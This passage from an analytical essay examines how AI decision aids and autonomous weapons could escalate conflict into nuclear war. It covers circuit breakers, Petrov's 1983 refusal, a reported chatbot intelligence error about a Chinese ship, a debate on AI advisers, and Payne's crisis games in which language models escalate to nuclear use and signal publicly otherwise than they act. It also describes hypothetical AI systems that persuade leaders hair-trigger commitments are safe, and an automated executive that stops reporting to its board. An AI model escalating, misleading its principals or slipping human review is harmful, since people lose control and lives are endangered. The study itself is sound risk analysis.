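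The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes a shared circuit breaker based on an "escalation metric", which would combine measures such as growth in the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and AI decision aids on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. Arms treaties would require the mechanism in every system. The article concedes that combat has no central control, and that an aggressor might take what it wants while staying below the threshold. In response, it proposes designing the metric to catch subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion.

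An exchange has a record of every price, but armies hide their numbers, and two enemies at war would hardly agree on whether a circuit breaker's threshold had been reached. The losing side would also be tempted to switch its breaker off. Altmann and Sauer explained that this would be hard to catch because autonomy is mostly a matter of software, no state would let foreigners inspect the software in its weapons, and a cheat could change it back minutes after an inspection. They suggested putting a "glass box" in each weapon to keep secure records of what passed between the machine and its operators. Investigators could then examine a suspected violation, which might discourage cheating but would not halt a battle.

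Even a perfect circuit breaker would do little in v.1a, because the missiles would be in the air before there was anything for its metric to measure. It would be more likely to work in the 2025 story, where the conflict escalates gradually.

The agreement would have to include every country whose weapons could join the exchange. Altmann and Sauer considered a deal among the leading powers to limit encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. They doubted that any country with such weapons would give up so much capability. They preferred a ban on the weapons themselves through the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By 2017, 19 governments had called for such a ban. The rule against attacking nuclear weapons looks like the easiest part of the deal to save, provided it also covered warning and command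 networks. A country that promised to leave its rival's warning system alone would lose some capability, but the rival would be less likely to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a nuclear war.

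## Whether human judgement or better AI would prevent such a war

v.1b ends in extinction only because the people watching the screens follow their instructions. In 1983 a Soviet officer in a similar position did not.

### The officer who reported a malfunction

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow, when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. The alert carried the system's highest confidence level, and protocol required Petrov to report it to his superiors immediately. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that Petrov instead called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as a missile in flight.

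Nazir and Imtiaz think that a retaliatory strike would otherwise have been "almost certain". That is probably too strong. Petrov had no missiles to fire. He passed warnings to people who could also have doubted them, and five missiles would have been a strange way to start a war against a country with thousands of warheads. In v.1b, the same team reads the screen and carries out the response, so nobody above it can catch a mistake. Petrov's case is good evidence that an officer can disbelieve a warning that a machine reports with high confidence, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had believed it.

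His refusal is weaker evidence that officers usually hesitate. If obedience ends the world, the people who survive to collect examples will find only refusals, however obedient most officers are. Without this selection effect, the refusal would be strong evidence, because an officer who fires on 10% of false alarms is 18 times as likely to refuse as one who fires on 95% of them.

Petrov also knew how the satellites worked and how they could fail. Nazir and Imtiaz contrast him with an official who receives an AI system's estimate that a launch is 94% probable and cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind it. That official would find it harder to say what might have gone wrong.

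A better detector would help by raising fewer false alarms, but people would also trust it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country averages one false alarm a century and one real surprise attack every thousand years, and that the detector catches every attack. Ten alarms in eleven are then false, and an officer who knows this has good reason to wait. If engineers cut false alarms to a tenth, an alarm is as likely to be real as false. An officer who used to fire on one alarm in ten might now fire on every one, so accidental launches would be as frequent as before.

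### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described a false alarm based on an AI system's mistake. According to the article, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, about a Chinese ship in the Middle East said to be carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces made plans to intercept the ship.

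The Special Operations Command analyst who wrote the report used AI twice, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The analyst first entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

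People caught the error, but only just before the planned operation. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), unnamed "officials" looked further into the report and found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. It isn't clear what made them look again.

The whole account rests on unnamed sources. Four described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military planes were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost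 led US to board China ship* (2026). IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that three senators soon demanded investigations into this and other reported AI failures.

"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. For a war to start, China would have had to answer the boarding with force, and the United States would have had to respond with force too. Neither side had orders to answer with annihilation. But the first half of the episode is very close to v.1b, since an AI system gave people false information about a foreign power's weapons and they began to act on it.

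Petrov knew he was looking at a machine's output, but the officials who prepared the raid apparently learned about the chatbot only when they checked. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format seems to have made the analysis look like ordinary intelligence. A person in the loop is a weaker safeguard if they don't know which claims came from a machine.

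The officials also had time. The cargo ship was slow and was not attacking anyone, and they could call off the operation with the planes already in the air. A team that believes missiles are coming has half an hour at most. Pressure within the Pentagon also favors less checking. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The Pentagon could easily count a last-minute review of the intelligence as one of those barriers. According to CNN, as relayed by Schuler, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

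### Would AI advisers warn their governments?

Perhaps better AI would have identified the cargo correctly. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI and existential risk, made a more ambitious version of this argument in the comments under Critch's 2021 post. He said that AI advisers that served their governments well would warn them if they were heading for annihilation, and that a few great powers could then bargain to avoid it. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with such advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

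His argument assumes intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what the people it works for want. Such a system can still be bad at its job. Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, wrote a different version of Flash War based on that possibility. In his version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at them. The systems make hair-trigger commitments, promises to attack at the slightest provocation. They tell the leaders about these commitments and sincerely persuade them that the strategy is safe.

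Something then triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that the AI systems are still their best hope. The systems bargain badly, and neither can predict how far the other will go, so they fight until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed for good. At every step, both the people and the systems do what seems best for their own side.

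Shulman found the delegation implausible, especially if it was complete and irreversible. He expected an AI system powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. Bargaining might still break down and destroy both sides, but on average this shouldn't surprise a government, because its AI would have been giving it well-calibrated odds.

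Clifton replied that leaders might misjudge what their systems can do. They might see AI outperform people in many fields and assume it must do so in this one too. Competition could make them deploy it before anyone had tested it properly. He added that governments have delegated to overconfident military bureaucracies before.

Shulman and Clifton disagree mainly about whether AI will become good at forecasting war before governments give it control. Shulman is probably right if it does, but otherwise good forecasts will come too late. The case of the Chinese ship slightly supports Clifton's view, because an analyst trusted a chatbot with a task it did badly and the error got far. But the analyst delegated only an assessment, and nobody gave the chatbot authority to order the raid.

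v.1a doesn't depend on this dispute, because its machines need only one simple rule and no talent for forecasting. Shulman's advisers would have to prevent it earlier, by talking the government out of the rule. It is hard to know how much their warning would add. Cold War leaders already knew that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and they kept their missiles ready anyway. An adviser with a good record could give them something new, such as a believable probability of accidental war under each policy, or a deal that the other side would accept.

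Critch's replies suggest how governments might ignore the warning. He imagined a company whose board tells its automated chief executive to stop checking in, because the meetings slow the company down. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. A government that feared a faster rival could likewise drop its generals' review of each alarm.

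He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to one, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. Similarly, the small daily chance of error in a detector wired to missiles adds up over decades. An adviser's small errors are less dangerous, because people can question its advice before they act.

In the same discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures would cause human extinction this century. He gave at most about a 3% chance to extinction through a unipolar takeover, in which one power gains control of the world. These are personal estimates, and neither is the probability of a flash war. They explain why he prioritised research on how AI-equipped companies and countries bargain with each other. He thought an extra researcher would do more good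 there because companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what its users want.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, answered that well-aligned AI could design AI that cooperates better. That seems plausible if governments have a few years without a crisis to ask for such AI and install it before a detector fails.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London tested how current AI behaves in command by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

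On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The models picked from 30 actions described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. For three of these levels, the table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached that level.

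| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even a minimal one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). Nazir and Imtiaz's summary, "They never chose peace", goes too far, because the models sometimes reduced the violence and Claude never started an all-out nuclear war.

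Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. The other two came from a rule that Payne added to represent technical failures, miscommunication and unauthorised acts. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's action with a more violent one and told only that model about the accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and accidents turned both into strategic nuclear war.

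This is the closest the evidence comes to Critch's malfunction. But Critch's detector fails in peacetime and causes the whole war by itself, whereas the accident in Payne's games was the last step in an escalation that GPT-5.2 had mostly carried out on purpose.

The games also give some idea of how well these models forecast. Without a deadline they were fairly accurate. Claude's predictions of its opponent's move were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. They did worse when the scenario set a deadline, because GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of these games compared with 17% of its open-ended ones. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning on the eleventh turn of twelve and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

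Payne's other examples of bad forecasts are less convincing. He describes Gemini as twice expecting restraint from GPT-5.2 just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. In one of those games, Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 chose something close to that, a final warning. The simulation then changed the move through an accident, which no forecaster could have predicted. An adviser to Country A could likewise estimate how often detectors fail, but not predict the day one would.

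In a more worrying case for Shulman, Claude was playing against a copy of itself and wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation. On the same turn, it escalated to 850, a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. But Shulman's advisers would be talking to human leaders, and a leader who read that sentence might have stopped.

The games also differ from Flash War because every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out strikes, so a model could gain from a move that kills everyone in Critch's stories. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. All three models are well behind the best ones now available, and Shulman was talking about AI far more capable than these.

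Human players would be a useful comparison. According to Payne, Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran crisis games with human experts in 2023 and found that AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. This is mild evidence against the idea that the mere presence of AI makes people more reckless.

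These games bear on the premises that the response is total and that nobody stops it, but not on whether a government would put a machine in charge, because Payne made that decision before the first turn. On that premise, he cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. This fits Schelling's reasoning about automatic threats. But when both sides in Payne's games had high credibility, conflict sped up instead of stopping. A government might therefore automate its threat to make it more credible and find that its opponent believes the threat but doesn't hold back.

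### Using machines to slow the decision

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. As Nazir and Imtiaz point out, the agreement does not cover AI in the warning and command systems that inform that decision. If both countries keep to it, they would avoid a nuclear version of v.1a, but v.1b would still be possible.

Nazir and Imtiaz favour a design called "default-to-delay", in which unusual data automatically slows the system down instead of speeding up the alert. If Country A's detector registered an apparent attack with no preceding crisis or sign of mobilisation, it would hold the alarm while it checked other sensors. The system would be designed to do what Petrov did on his own judgement. This would help in both of Critch's stories, and unlike a shared circuit breaker, it doesn't require the enemy's agreement.

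But sometimes the unusual data will come from a real attack. An enemy who knew about the rule might feed strange signals into the system to buy time. And a country with only a few missiles in known silos may lose them while its computers are still checking.
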